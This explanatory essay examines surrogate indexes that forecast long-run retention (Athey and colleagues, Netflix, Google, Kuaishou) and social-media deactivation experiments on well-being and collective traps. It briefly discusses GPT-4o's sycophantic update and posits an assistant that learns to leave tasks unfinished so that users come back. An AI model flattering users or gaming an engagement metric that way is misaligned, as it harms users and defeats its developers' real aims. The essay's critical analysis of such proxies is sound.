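Suppose each extra active day in week one has been associated with a 4-percentage-point increase in 90-day retention, and a new model adds 0.1 active days per user. The forecast gain in retention is then 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 percentage points.

With several surrogates, the index weights each by how well it has predicted retention in the historical data. If a new model raises active days but lowers the number of finished tasks, the team can use these weights instead of deciding for itself which change matters more.

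The forecast is usually less noisy than a direct measurement. Many people stop using an assistant for reasons that can't be predicted from their first week, such as a change of job, and h averages over all of these. This helps with retention, where a direct test can need millions of users per group. But the extra precision is only useful if the forecast estimates the right quantity.

### What has to be true

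Athey and colleagues state three assumptions. In the symbols below, ⊥ means "is independent of" and the vertical bar means "given".

- Random assignment: within the A/B test, nothing about a user influences which model they get, except possibly characteristics in X that the analyst adjusts for. In symbols, W ⊥ (S(0), S(1), Y(0), Y(1)) | X, where Y(1) is the user's outcome with the new model and Y(0) their outcome with the old one, and likewise for S.
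- Surrogacy: among users with the same early behavior and characteristics, those with the new model are as likely to stay as those with the old one. In symbols, W ⊥ Y | S, X within the A/B test.
- Comparability: early behavior and characteristics predict the outcome equally well and in the same way in both datasets. If P records which dataset a user belongs to, P ⊥ Y | S, X.

The two datasets must also overlap, since h gives little information about kinds of behavior that no past user showed. The developer can ensure random assignment by running the test properly, but the other two assumptions are about people's behavior, and good experimental practice doesn't make them true.

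Surrogacy comes from medicine, where the statistician Ross Prentice proposed it in 1989 as the criterion for replacing a slow outcome such as death with a faster one such as tumor size. This criterion is much stronger than correlation, because the surrogate has to account for everything the treatment does to the slow outcome, including through side effects.

In the example, suppose the new model also makes confident mistakes that erode users' trust without affecting how often they open the app in the first week. If this lowers 90-day retention by 0.6 points, the true effect is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points. The developer releases a model that lowers retention because the forecast showed a gain. Testing it on ten times as many people would make the developer more certain of the 0.4-point forecast without correcting the error.

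A treatment can improve an early measurement and still worsen the long-run outcome that the measurement was supposed to predict. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. The best-known case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s. Heart-attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed those heartbeats, hoping to save lives. The trial enrolled patients whose irregular heartbeats had already responded to a drug, then randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking the corresponding placebos. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but also more than doubled the death rate through some other effect.

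Adding surrogates can help. Suppose the developer also asks users in week one how much they trust the answers, and the new model lowers their average score by 0.3 points. If each point of trust went with 2 points of retention among equally active users, the forecast becomes 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which is correct. Athey and colleagues make the same point with an advertising example. An index based only on clicks will overrate a clickbait ad if past ads were informative, but one that includes time spent on the seller's website will probably be less biased.

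But no early measurement can capture trust that users lose in the third month, when they find out that the assistant's tax advice was wrong. Sigerson and colleagues point out that a permanent product change violates the classical assumption by definition, because it keeps affecting people after the experiment ends. A new model, for example, keeps answering questions after week two. The method can still work under the further assumption that the early effects predict the later ones well.

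### When keen users distort the forecast

Surrogacy can fail even if the new model affects retention only through early behavior. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) gives an example in which a hidden trait U, how keen a person is on AI, influences both early and later use. Early use is S = W + U, where W is 1 for people who get the new model and 0 for those who don't, and later use is Y = S + U. The new model raises early use by 1, which raises later use by 1, and has no other effect.

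In data from before the new model, W is 0, so S equals U and Y equals 2S. The index therefore predicts two units of later use for each unit of early use. In the A/B test, it forecasts a gain of 2 when the true gain is 1. Half of the relationship in the earlier data came from keen people using the product more both early and late, and a new model can't make people keener just by getting them to open the app.

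Confounding of this kind is hard to avoid in data about product use. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe broadly expected it, because people with more free time are more active both now and later. A 21-month experiment that varied the number of ads on Pandora showed that estimates of long-run effects from observational data were often biased, and some had the wrong sign, even with detailed controls.

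Comparability can also fail. If an assistant's users a year ago were mostly programmers who stayed if the code worked, and this year's are mostly students who leave when exams end, the same number of active days in week one would predict different long-run retention for the two groups. Kallus and Mao (2020), in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects*, say that the strong conditions usually placed on surrogates "almost always fail in practice". Anyone using the index therefore needs to know how far off its forecasts are when these conditions fail.

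### Forecasting nine years of employment from eighteen months

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a program whose long-run effect they already knew. In the 1980s, California's Greater Avenues to Independence program offered job assistance to welfare recipients. In Riverside County, 4,405 people were randomly assigned to the program and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the program raised the share of people employed in an average quarter by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of 1.2 points.

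The researchers set aside Riverside's long-run results and tried to recover the 6.4 from early data. Their historical dataset covered 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego and did not record who had been in the program. The surrogates were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters. The table compares the index with a naive forecast, which assumes the average effect so far will continue.

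| Quarters of data | Index, in points | Standard error of index | Naive forecast, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 0.4 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 11.7 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 0.7 | 10.8 |
| 24 | 6.4 | 0.9 | 8.5 |

With six quarters of data, the index came close to the true effect on employment, while the naive forecast was almost double it. Riverside had urged people to take any job they could find, which produced a large early gain that later shrank. The index accounted for this because it was based on how early employment predicted later employment in the other counties. For earnings, it forecast a gain of $239 a quarter, and the true gain was $249.

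With one quarter of data, however, the index did worse than the naive forecast. Its standard error did not reveal the problem, because it measures random variation and not the possibility that the assumptions are wrong. An analyst using the index would have reported a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.7 points. A developer who forecasts a year from two weeks of data has seen about 4% of the period, which is closer to one quarter out of 36 (about 3%) than to six (about 17%). Jobs and apps may differ too much for this comparison to be strong evidence, but it is a reason to be cautious.

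Because the researchers had the long-run data, they could also check the assumptions. Among people with the same background and the same first-quarter outcomes, those in the program later had an employment rate 5.2 percentage points higher than those in the control group, so one quarter of data didn't capture the whole effect. When the comparison used six quarters of outcomes, the gap fell to 0.4 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

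Comparability did not hold when tested, because employment in Riverside was about 1.1 points lower than among people elsewhere with the same background and the same first six quarters, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The forecast was still sound because a shortfall that applies to everyone lowers both groups' averages equally and cancels when the analyst subtracts one from the other. It would not have cancelled if it had varied with people's early employment.

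A developer facing a deadline can't run these tests, since they require the missing long-run outcome. Athey and colleagues prove that the main assumptions can't be tested with the data the method uses. Without the assumptions, those data put only loose limits on the effect. If the researchers had dropped the surrogacy assumption, their six quarters of data would have been consistent with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points.

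They could also tell that six quarters of data were enough only because they already knew the long-run effect. They propose that researchers build a public library of surrogates that have matched long-run results in several studies, so that later users can rely on a track record instead of having to argue that a surrogate is valid. Large web platforms run enough experiments to build such a record themselves.

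### Netflix: two weeks against two months

The 95% agreement between Netflix's launch decisions after two weeks and after two months comes from *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). The 200 tests of personalization algorithms had 1,098 test arms, groups that each received a different new version. For each arm, the researchers used 14 days of data to forecast the average daily outcome over 63 days, then measured that average directly. Their index was an "auto-surrogate", which uses only earlier readings of the same outcome.

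The 95% is the share of cases in which the forecast and the direct measurement led to the same statistical conclusion. It may be slightly too high, because the researchers also report that 86.5% of the forecasts and 79% of the direct measurements showed no significant effect, and those shares allow at most 92.5% agreement. High agreement is also easy to reach when most changes have no measurable effect. Predicting no significant effect for every arm, without looking at the data, would have matched the direct measurement 79% of the time.

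Recall and precision are more informative. Recall is the share of real winners that the forecast finds, and precision is the share of the forecast's winners that are real. With a real winner defined as an arm that showed a significant gain after 63 days, recall was 65% and precision was 79%. For every 100 real winners, the index would have found 65 and also approved about 17 arms that showed no significant gain after 63 days. None of the arms it approved was significantly harmful after 63 days.

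Zhang and colleagues argue that these error rates are acceptable because two-week tests let a company run more of them. They calculate that about 53% more tests would make up for the missed winners, and that the shorter cycle allows up to 300% more. This assumes that additional tests cost little and that the supply of good ideas doesn't run out. Both assumptions are plausible for adjustments to a recommender, but a developer of assistants can't cheaply train three more models in the time it saves.

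The test was also fairly easy. The first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, so the forecast already contained part of the answer. Retention on day 90 would not have this overlap. Both measurements also came from the same people, so a group that happened to contain more enthusiastic viewers would have looked good in both. Finally, all 200 tests concerned one kind of change. Replacing an assistant's model may well be a radical change, and participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop warned that auto-surrogates can do badly with new products and radical changes to existing ones.

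Within those limits, simple indexes seem hard to improve on. Workshop participants said that an early measurement of the outcome itself often predicts the long-run effect as well as an elaborate combination of variables, and they distrusted combinations that nobody could explain. If an index falls, the team wants to know why, and learning that the model weighted 200 variables doesn't help them fix the product.

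### Google: choosing a proxy from past experiments

Developers can also learn an index from past experiments instead of past users. Each experiment shows how much a change moved the early metrics and the long-run outcome, so the analyst can look for early metrics whose movements predict movements in the long-run outcome. Random assignment balances people's free time between the groups, so it no longer distorts the relationship.

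Chance differences between groups cause a subtler distortion, which Sigerson and colleagues illustrate with placebo experiments, where both groups get the same product. One group still happens to have slightly keener users, who are more active early and more likely to stay. Across hundreds of such experiments, early activity therefore appears to predict long-run gains, even though the product caused none. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random and compare the early effect in one half with the long-run effect in the other, so that the same chance imbalance can't influence both.

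Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, did this kind of work on a large recommendation system at Google. The long-run outcome was daily active users, averaged over the last seven days of a 30-day test. They examined 70 early metrics in over 300 experiments and found that the metrics most sensitive to changes were the least correlated with the long-run outcome. Early daily active users had the highest correlation but the lowest sensitivity. An analyst choosing an early metric therefore has to trade off how often it detects an effect against how closely it tracks the long-run outcome.

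Their method searches for weighted averages of the metrics where no other weights would improve sensitivity without reducing correlation. The team then picked one by judgment and tried it on more than 500 experiments from the following six months. It showed a significant effect 8.5 times as often as early daily active users did. When the long-run outcome had clearly changed, the proxy detected the change 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for early daily active users. It never showed a significant effect in the wrong direction in those experiments, although the researchers had seen this in fewer than 1% of experiments in other analyses.

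Those error rates cover only experiments with a clear long-run result, and most of the proxy's detections come from other experiments. The reported rates imply that at most about a fifth of the experiments in which the proxy moved significantly also had a significant long-run change in daily users. For the rest, Zito and colleagues could show only that the long-run outcome moved in the same direction as the proxy on average. A team that launches on this proxy is mostly acting on effects that nobody has confirmed individually, so the researchers recommend keeping some users on the old version of everything launched with its help, to check whether the launches did any good overall.

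Netflix has gone further toward judging proxies by the decisions they lead to. Its researchers used 123 past tests to estimate how much the company would have gained in the long run under several launch rules (*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, 2025). The comparison favored a new proxy, which Netflix adopted and has since calculated for 257 tests.

All these records apply only to changes like those already tried. Workshop participants told Sigerson and colleagues that an index learned from experiments with notifications could be very misleading for experiments with ranking. The records also include few disasters, because teams stop tests that are going badly before they can measure the long-run outcome. An index may therefore have been checked on hundreds of small improvements but hardly any seriously harmful changes, which are the most important to detect.

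### Failures too small to notice

A developer might hope to detect a bad forecast once some real outcomes arrive. Users don't all join a test on the same day, so the first to join reach day 90 before the rest. In one of Chen's examples, a streaming service adds people to a test over twelve weeks and reviews it after four months, when the 90-day outcome is known for about a third of them.

Chen studied whether those early outcomes would expose a faulty index. In an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, he hid most of the purchases and tried to recover the campaign's effect from customers' earlier behavior. The index was off by about a quarter, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7.2% of the time. A test designed to detect the problem did so in just 11% of repetitions. The same kind of test found the violation in an advertising experiment with 14 million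 users. In simulations, larger samples let the test detect smaller violations but also narrowed the confidence intervals, so at every sample size some violations were too small to detect but large enough to make the intervals miss the true effect.

He recommends using the early outcomes to correct the forecast instead of merely testing it. In its simplest form, the correction is:

corrected effect = forecast for everyone + (measured effect − forecast), both among users whose outcome is known

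Suppose the index forecasts a gain of 0.4 points for all users. Among those who have reached day 90, it forecast a gain of 0.5, but the measured effect was −0.1. The corrected estimate is 0.4 + (−0.1 − 0.5) = −0.2 points, which is the true effect in the earlier example. A full version gives the forecasts more weight the better they predict.

The correction doesn't depend on surrogacy, but it loses much of the index's precision because it again relies on measured retention in a fraction of the sample. It also assumes that people who joined early resemble those who joined late. And it requires some users to have reached day 90, so it can't help a developer who must decide after two weeks.

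### Long-run outcomes as a training target

So far the index has only been used to evaluate finished products. Recommender systems are also trained directly on long-run outcomes. The clearest published example comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* describes a system that learns to shorten the time between a user's visits.

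Each time someone asks for more videos, eight existing models predict how the person will react to each candidate, for example by watching to the end, liking it or commenting. The learning system sets the weight of each prediction, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted totals. If the user leaves at noon and comes back at two, the system gets a two-hour penalty, and training changes the weights to keep the sum of these penalties low over many visits.

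This signal posed three problems. Events in the news and other things unrelated to the videos affect how soon people return, so the system divides each gap between visits by the gap it predicted. Heavy users return quickly whatever they see and would dominate training, so the engineers trained separate policies for heavy and lighter users. The penalty arrives hours or days after the choice that caused it, so the engineers also rewarded watch time, likes, follows, comments and shares to give the system something to learn from in the meantime. The result therefore can't be credited to retention alone.

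In a live comparison with an older automatic tuning method, the gains grew for about 100 days. By then, people opened the app 0.45% more often, and there were 0.2% more daily users. Next-day retention was up 0.053% and seven-day retention 0.063%. These effects are substantial for an app this large. But app opens rose more than eight times as much as next-day retention, which suggests that the system mostly got people who would have returned anyway to return sooner. It was trained to do this, since it received a smaller penalty when someone checked the app every hour than when someone enjoyed a long visit each evening.

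Other work describes much shorter periods as long-term. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) aims to improve "long-term user satisfaction" with music recommendations. The reward for each track is 1 if the user likes it, plus a tenth of the fraction of the track the user listened to. The system maximizes the total reward over one unbroken run of recommended tracks, with later tracks counting for less.

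This improves on choosing each track separately, because a song can put a listener in the mood for the next one or make them stop. But it adds up momentary approvals within one sitting and doesn't record whether the listener came back the next day. The evidence is also indirect, because the researchers calculated it from old logs and a model of listeners' reactions, which they acknowledge can't replace a live test. On the estimate they consider most reliable, their system's reward was 4% higher than that of a system trained to predict the next track and 2% higher than that of one trained only on tracks people had liked or heard in full.

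Developers of assistants could also train on a surrogate index, much as Meta trains its AI characters on reward models that stand in for engagement. The index would supply a score within days instead of months. But training optimizes for the index far more heavily than a launch decision does. A workshop participant gave Sigerson and colleagues an example of how the prediction can fail. Past experiments might show that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60. If a team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, engagement on day 7 will rise, but the reason it predicted engagement on day 60 will be gone.

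An assistant could raise active days in week one in a similar way, by leaving each task slightly unfinished so that the user has to come back the next day. The 4 points of retention per active day came from people who returned because the assistant had been useful. Training rewards both kinds of return equally, so if leaving tasks unfinished is the easier way to raise active days, the assistant will learn to do it. Kuaishou's system has some protection against this because it keeps learning from real returns, whereas an index fitted once to old data would keep rewarding unfinished tasks.

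### A perfect forecast of the wrong outcome

Even if none of these problems arose and an index predicted every model's effect on 90-day retention exactly, a developer would learn only which model keeps more users, not whether those users are better off. The analyst chooses the outcome Y in the first step, when deciding what h should predict, and no later step tests whether Y was the right choice.

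OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, for example, reportedly brought test users back more often. A surrogate index would probably have forecast higher retention from those returns, and the forecast might have been right. If so, comparing it with actual retention three months later would have confirmed that the index worked.

In principle, Y could be a measure of well-being a year later, and the same A/B test might then lead to the opposite conclusion. If each extra active day had been associated with 4 points more retention but half a point less on a 100-point well-being scale, the forecast for a model that adds 0.1 active days would be a 0.4-point rise in retention and a 0.05-point drop in well-being.

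To fit such an index, a developer would need to know how past users were doing long after they started, which app logs don't record. Even with that information, the half point might not be caused by the assistant. Lonely people may both use it more and feel worse, just as keen people use a product more both early and late. To measure the effect of use, researchers have to change how much randomly chosen people use a product.

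## Paying people to quit: social media deactivation experiments

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen people to stop using a service for a few weeks and compare them with people who keep using it. Economists have run these experiments mainly on social media, which many people open every day and say they use more than they would like.

Comparing heavy users with light users is not a substitute for an experiment. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) calculated what they would have concluded from such comparisons, or from following the same people over time, without an experiment. Both methods were wrong in unpredictable directions, sometimes suggesting a benefit where the experiment found harm, or the reverse.

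### The price of stopping and the effect of stopping

Researchers often begin by asking each person to name the smallest payment they would accept to stop using the service for, say, four weeks. Economists call this amount the person's willingness to accept. People might exaggerate it to get more money, so researchers commonly draw the actual offer at random. Anyone who named a price above the offer keeps the service and gets nothing, while everyone else gets the full offer and has to stop.

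Suppose four weeks of Instagram are worth $40 to a student. She does best to ask for exactly $40 to give them up. If she asks for $60 and the offer is $50, she misses the chance to get $50 for something worth $40 to her. If she asks for $20 and the offer is $30, she has to give them up for less than they are worth to her.

The researchers then take people who would stop for an affordable sum and randomly assign some of them to stay off the platform. They check whether those people stay off, and later ask both groups how they spent their time and how they feel. Some researchers also measure use after the payments end.

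Willingness to accept, like retention, depends on what users expect to lose by leaving, though a price also shows how much they expect to lose. Comparing the groups shows what happened to people who did leave.

### Four weeks without Facebook in 2018

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues advertised a study to 1.9 million Facebook users and randomized 2,897 of them. Some deactivated their accounts for the four weeks before the US midterm election of November 2018.

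People who deactivated their accounts spent less time online and more time on offline activities, such as watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They knew less about the news, were less politically polarized, and reported higher well-being. When Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues later ranked seven earlier experiments by the size of the effect on well-being, the 2018 study came in the middle. The benefit was greater for people who had felt worse at the start.

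The result most relevant to retention is that, after the payments stopped, people who had spent four weeks away used Facebook much less than the control group and put a lower price on it than before. Before the experiment, anyone who measured satisfaction by counting returning users would have counted all of them as satisfied.

Participants may have overestimated what they would lose by leaving Facebook, or the break may have weakened a habit. Either way, how often they had returned to Facebook before the break overstated its value to them. Judging a product's value requires comparing life with it to life without it, and daily users have no recent experience of the latter. This is a problem for economists who defend retention as a signal of quality, because they assume that people learn a product's value by using it.

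### Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram in 2020

Two of the same economists then led a much larger study with Meta, which owns both platforms. Some of its authors were Meta employees. The academic authors took no pay from Meta and had the final say over the analysis and text, and Meta could not block publication.

Meta put invitations at the top of users' feeds and, on September 23, 2020, deactivated the accounts of those who took part. A randomly chosen 27% received $150 for staying away for six weeks, until just after the presidential election. The rest formed the control group and received $25 for staying away for one week. Both groups knew they were in a study about deactivation, which made it less likely that one group would give the answers it thought the researchers wanted. Because the control group also stayed away for a week, the results show the effect of five additional weeks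 away.

Before and after the deactivation period, participants rated how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks, on a five-point scale from "never" to "all of the time". The researchers combined the three answers into an index and measured effects on it in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores normally differ.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
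| People in the main sample | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Change in time on the platform, minutes a day | −37 | −20 |
| Change in time on all phone apps, minutes a day | −9 | No clear change |
| Improvement in the index, standard deviations | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| New position of a person who started at the 50th percentile | 52.4th | 51.6th |

On a given day, between 15% and 20% of people in the deactivation groups used the platform anyway, compared with about 90% of the control groups. The table's estimates correct for this by dividing the difference between the groups by the share of normal use that the payments eliminated. For Facebook, this means dividing a difference of about 0.052 by 0.871, which gives 0.060.

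These effects are small. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, answers improved by 0.038 of a step on the five-step scale. That is equivalent to about one person in 26 moving up a single step, for example from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often", while nobody else changed. A review of 419 trials found that psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioral therapy improve well-being by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. Leaving Facebook had about 22% of that effect and leaving Instagram about 15%.

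The Instagram result is also less certain. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 2% of the time, but the study tested 61 outcomes, most of them political, and the result did not meet the researchers' threshold after they corrected for the number of outcomes.

An average can hide larger effects on some users. Leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.111 standard deviations among women aged 18 to 24, and by less than half as much in every other group. Leaving Facebook had a larger effect on people over 35. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, and the difference between the four Instagram groups could be due to chance (p = 0.062), so a second study would need to confirm the pattern.

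People who deactivated Facebook spent about three-quarters of the time they saved on other apps, and those who deactivated Instagram spent all of it on other apps. The study therefore mostly compares each platform with other apps, such as TikTok, YouTube and web browsers. If those apps have similar effects on mood, leaving Facebook or Instagram will change mood little, even if all the apps together do considerable harm.

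### Use that people would prefer to limit

Someone may be glad to have an app and still spend too long on it. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tried to measure how much social media use comes from self-control problems. Their experiment involved more than 2,000 smartphone users, according to a 2021 draft of the paper.

The researchers used two treatments to separate habit from lack of self-control. They paid some people to use social media less for a limited time. These people continued to use it less after the payments ended, which suggests that social media use is habit-forming, meaning that use today increases use tomorrow.

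The second treatment was a tool that let people limit their own future screen time. It offered no reward for using less, but many people adopted it, and their use fell substantially. They evidently expected to use their phones more than they wanted to, since otherwise they would have had no reason to limit themselves.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song fitted a model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. On that estimate, a person who scrolls for 100 minutes a day would stop after about 69 if they could stick to the amount they would choose in advance. Participants also reported being less likely to lose sleep or use their phones to procrastinate, according to *Hooked on your smartphone?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR).

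The 31% estimate depends on the model, since nobody can directly observe how long a person would scroll with perfect self-control. The behavioral evidence behind it is easier to trust, because people chose the limits themselves and then used their phones less.

Retention would not reveal this problem. Someone who would prefer to spend 69 minutes on an app rather than 100 still opens it every day, and a perfect tool for limiting use might not change the return rate. Measuring success by minutes of use would count the unwanted 31 minutes as a success.

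The experiment also casts doubt on the assumption in Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model that users correctly predict what each visit will be worth to them. Participants in *Digital Addiction* seemed to pay little attention to how habits form and to be only partly aware of their self-control problems.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

A person with perfect self-control and foresight can also keep using a product they wish did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this in 2023 with more than 1,000 students at US colleges. They asked TikTok and Instagram users to put a price on four weeks without the platform in three situations.

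In the first, the student would deactivate their account while everyone else continued as before. In the second, the researchers would also have asked all other participating students at their college to deactivate for money. In the third, the student chose whether everyone taking part, including themselves, would deactivate or nobody would. The group deactivation would go ahead only if the researchers could recruit two-thirds of the students at the college.

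| Situation | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Leave while others stay | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| Leave when others have also been asked to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| Everyone leaves together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The fall from $55 to $39 is an ordinary network effect, because a platform is less useful with fewer people on it. The change of sign in the last row is more surprising. In the first situation, 92% of TikTok users and 86% of Instagram users wanted to be paid to leave, but 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid for everyone to leave.

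The two answers are consistent because they compare the present with different alternatives. Let u(me, others) be a student's well-being in dollars, where each entry is 1 for using TikTok and 0 for not using it, and set u(0, 0), a campus without TikTok, to zero. The first and third answers then give:

u(1, 1) − u(0, 1) = 55

u(1, 1) − u(0, 0) = −24

The second equation means that using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24. Substituting this into the first gives u(0, 1) = −24 − 55 = −79. Being the only student without TikTok is therefore $79 worse than being on a campus where nobody has it. For Instagram, the same calculation gives −6 − 47, or −$53. Both calculations treat the whole group as one average student and assume that a group deactivation removes the platform entirely.

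If every student on a campus had these average TikTok values, each would be $24 better off if TikTok disappeared, but anyone who quit alone would go from −$24 to −$79. Everyone would therefore stay, without acting on impulse or making a mistake, and retention would be 100%. Bursztyn and his co-authors call this a product market trap and compare it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

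An ordinary A/B test can't detect the trap because it changes the product for randomly chosen individuals while most of the people around them keep using the platform. Users in both test groups are therefore choosing between −$24 and −$79.

A company can even raise retention by making life worse for people who leave. Suppose a change to TikTok makes being the only student without it $10 worse and doesn't benefit users. Students would then want $65 to quit instead of $55, and anyone who was close to leaving would stay. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (*Product market traps in social media*, 2026) suspect that some existing features work this way. For example, TikTok hides comments on videos from people without an account, and X doesn't show them full threads.

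The platforms also harm people who never appear in retention figures. Among students who did not use TikTok, 83% would have paid for everyone else to leave it, and for Instagram the figure was 56%. As a platform grows, more of its new users may join because staying out has become unpleasant, so growth can be a sign that more people feel trapped.

When asked directly, about a third of the students who used TikTok and 57% of those who used Instagram said they would prefer to live in a world without the platform. The most common reason these users gave for still using it was fear of missing out (76% for Instagram and 40% for TikTok). Others mentioned entertainment, information or addiction.

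### Doubts about the trap

The TikTok figures are not entirely consistent. Sixty percent of users would have paid for everyone on campus to take a four-week break from it, but only 33% wanted a world without it. Some students may like the idea of a month offline together without wanting TikTok to disappear permanently.

Students may also have answered carelessly if they thought the group deactivation would never happen. Those in the Instagram survey estimated its likelihood at about 45% on average. But students who thought it more likely were more willing to pay for it, so doubt probably made the result look weaker than it was.

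Another possibility is that students were expressing a dislike of technology companies or of other people's phone use. To test this, Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map and navigation apps, which nobody uses for fear of being left out. Students also valued these apps less when asked about leaving together rather than alone, so something other than fear of missing out may explain part of the fall for TikTok and Instagram. But the value they put on map apps remained large and positive, and only 5% of respondents said they would prefer a world without them.

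The sample is a more serious limitation. College students live close together and follow one another's social lives, so they may fear exclusion more than older users do. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to join the deactivation study, and people who dislike a platform may have been more willing to volunteer. Some of the researchers have founded a company, Nomo, that organizes group breaks from social media, which gives them a financial interest in the idea.

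The result for Instagram, a payment of $6 for four weeks, is also fairly close to zero, and more than half of its users would not have paid anything. There is stronger evidence that many people are trapped than that the average user is.

### How much the well-being results can support

The small effects in 2020 are consistent with earlier results, which varied widely. In the seven previous experiments that lasted at least a week, effects ranged from 0.02 standard deviations, which was indistinguishable from zero in a sample of 151 people, to 0.47 in a sample of 140. The average, weighted toward the more precise studies, was 0.11. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues found about half that for Facebook, with some 18,000 people completing the final survey. Small studies tend to overstate the effects they detect, as Kohavi and his co-authors showed with the rounded buttons, and researchers had published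 an analysis plan in advance for only two of the seven.

All these results rely on what people say about themselves. Participants know they have quit Facebook, and someone who has just gone six weeks without it may want to believe it was worth the trouble. The control group's short break reduces this problem in the 2020 study but can't eliminate it. The mood questions were also only three items in a long survey about politics.

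The results also don't show how long the improvement lasts. People may enjoy a break at first because it is new, then miss the platform more as the months pass. They may also need longer than six weeks to find something better to do, in which case the long-term benefit would be larger than the one measured. The election is a smaller concern, because people who were more engaged in politics did not benefit significantly more than others.

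Meta showed the Facebook invitation to 10.6 million users, and fewer than 1% completed the experiment. To enter, users had to be willing to leave Facebook for $25 a week. People with the most to lose, such as those who find customers there, probably wanted more money and so never joined the sample.

The trap is one reason the same experiments might understate the harm. A person who quits alone escapes whatever is unpleasant about the platform but also suffers from being left out, and the 0.060 is the net of both effects. If everyone quit together, nobody would be left out. The closest evidence comes from 2004 and 2005, when Facebook opened to one college after another, so students on the same campus gained access at about the same time. A study that used this timing found that Facebook worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 40% more than the effect of individuals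 leaving in 2020. The comparison is only suggestive, because Facebook then had no news feed and its users were all students.

### Should well-being scores overrule choices?

Users want around $50 to give up Instagram for four weeks, yet people who gave it up reported feeling slightly better, if anything. A company that trusts its retention figures could argue that the price shows how much people value Instagram, while the survey measures only their mood.

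People care about things other than mood. Someone may stay on Facebook to follow a sister's cancer treatment and be more anxious as a result. If they leave and their anxiety falls, that doesn't mean they are better off without the news. Similarly, people who left Facebook in the 2018 experiment felt better but knew less about current events, and some of them may have thought the improvement in mood wasn't worth it. When that improvement is as small as 0.041 standard deviations, even a modest benefit of another kind could outweigh it.

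This objection works well against a researcher who relies on mood scores alone, but it has less force against the evidence on self-control and the trap, which comes from people's choices. Participants in *Digital Addiction* chose to limit their own screen time, and the students in the trap experiment made choices that could cost them money. Anyone who thinks choices reveal what people value has to count these as well as the daily return to the app. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the screen-time experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) accordingly recommend helping users act on their own long-run preferences, which does not require anyone to decide for them how happy they should be.

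It is still unclear which choice should count when a person's choices conflict. Someone who sets a limit in the morning and regrets it in the evening may have been too strict in the morning. It seems reasonable to trust the choice made with more information and less temptation, but that is a judgment about the person's interests, and the data can't show whether it is right.

A student who would pay for everyone to leave TikTok is also choosing for classmates who enjoy it. Forty percent of its users would not have paid for that, and some of them would have lost a lot. The students' answers are good evidence of how the platform affects each of them, but they don't show that anyone should shut it down.

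A developer could learn from this dispute without resolving it by offering a random group of users an easy way to cap their daily use and seeing how many accept. If hardly anyone does, the company has some reason to think that users endorse the time they spend. If many do, a high return rate is weaker evidence that they are satisfied.

### The missing experiment with AI assistants

No published study seems to have paid regular users of an AI assistant to give it up for several weeks and then measured how they felt. Nor does any seem to have compared how much users would need to be paid to quit on their own with how much they would need if everyone quit together. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, it took the model away from nearly everyone at once, so there was no comparison group.

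In such an experiment, a person paid to stop using ChatGPT could switch to a rival, so the researchers would have to either track the use of other apps or pay people to avoid all assistants. The first approach would show whether one product is worse than its competitors, and the second would show whether people are better off using an assistant at all.

The experiment would also have to last long enough for the benefits to show. Someone who loses an assistant while looking for a job may feel calmer after four weeks but send worse applications, and a mood survey would miss the worse applications. The researchers would need to track outcomes such as finished work, income and time with friends, and to ask people at the end whether they wanted the assistant back and at what price.

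The collective trap may be weaker for assistants than for social media, because an assistant can answer a question about a lease even if none of the user's friends use it. But a student whose classmates write their essays with an assistant may feel forced to do the same, and so may an employee whose colleagues now finish reports in half the time. Such users might want a large payment to be the only one who stops, yet still prefer that nobody in the class or office had the assistant. Retention among them would be high despite that preference. The three questions Bursztyn and his co-authors asked students could show whether such users are common.

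Researchers have more often worked in the other direction, by assigning people to use a chatbot and following them for several weeks.

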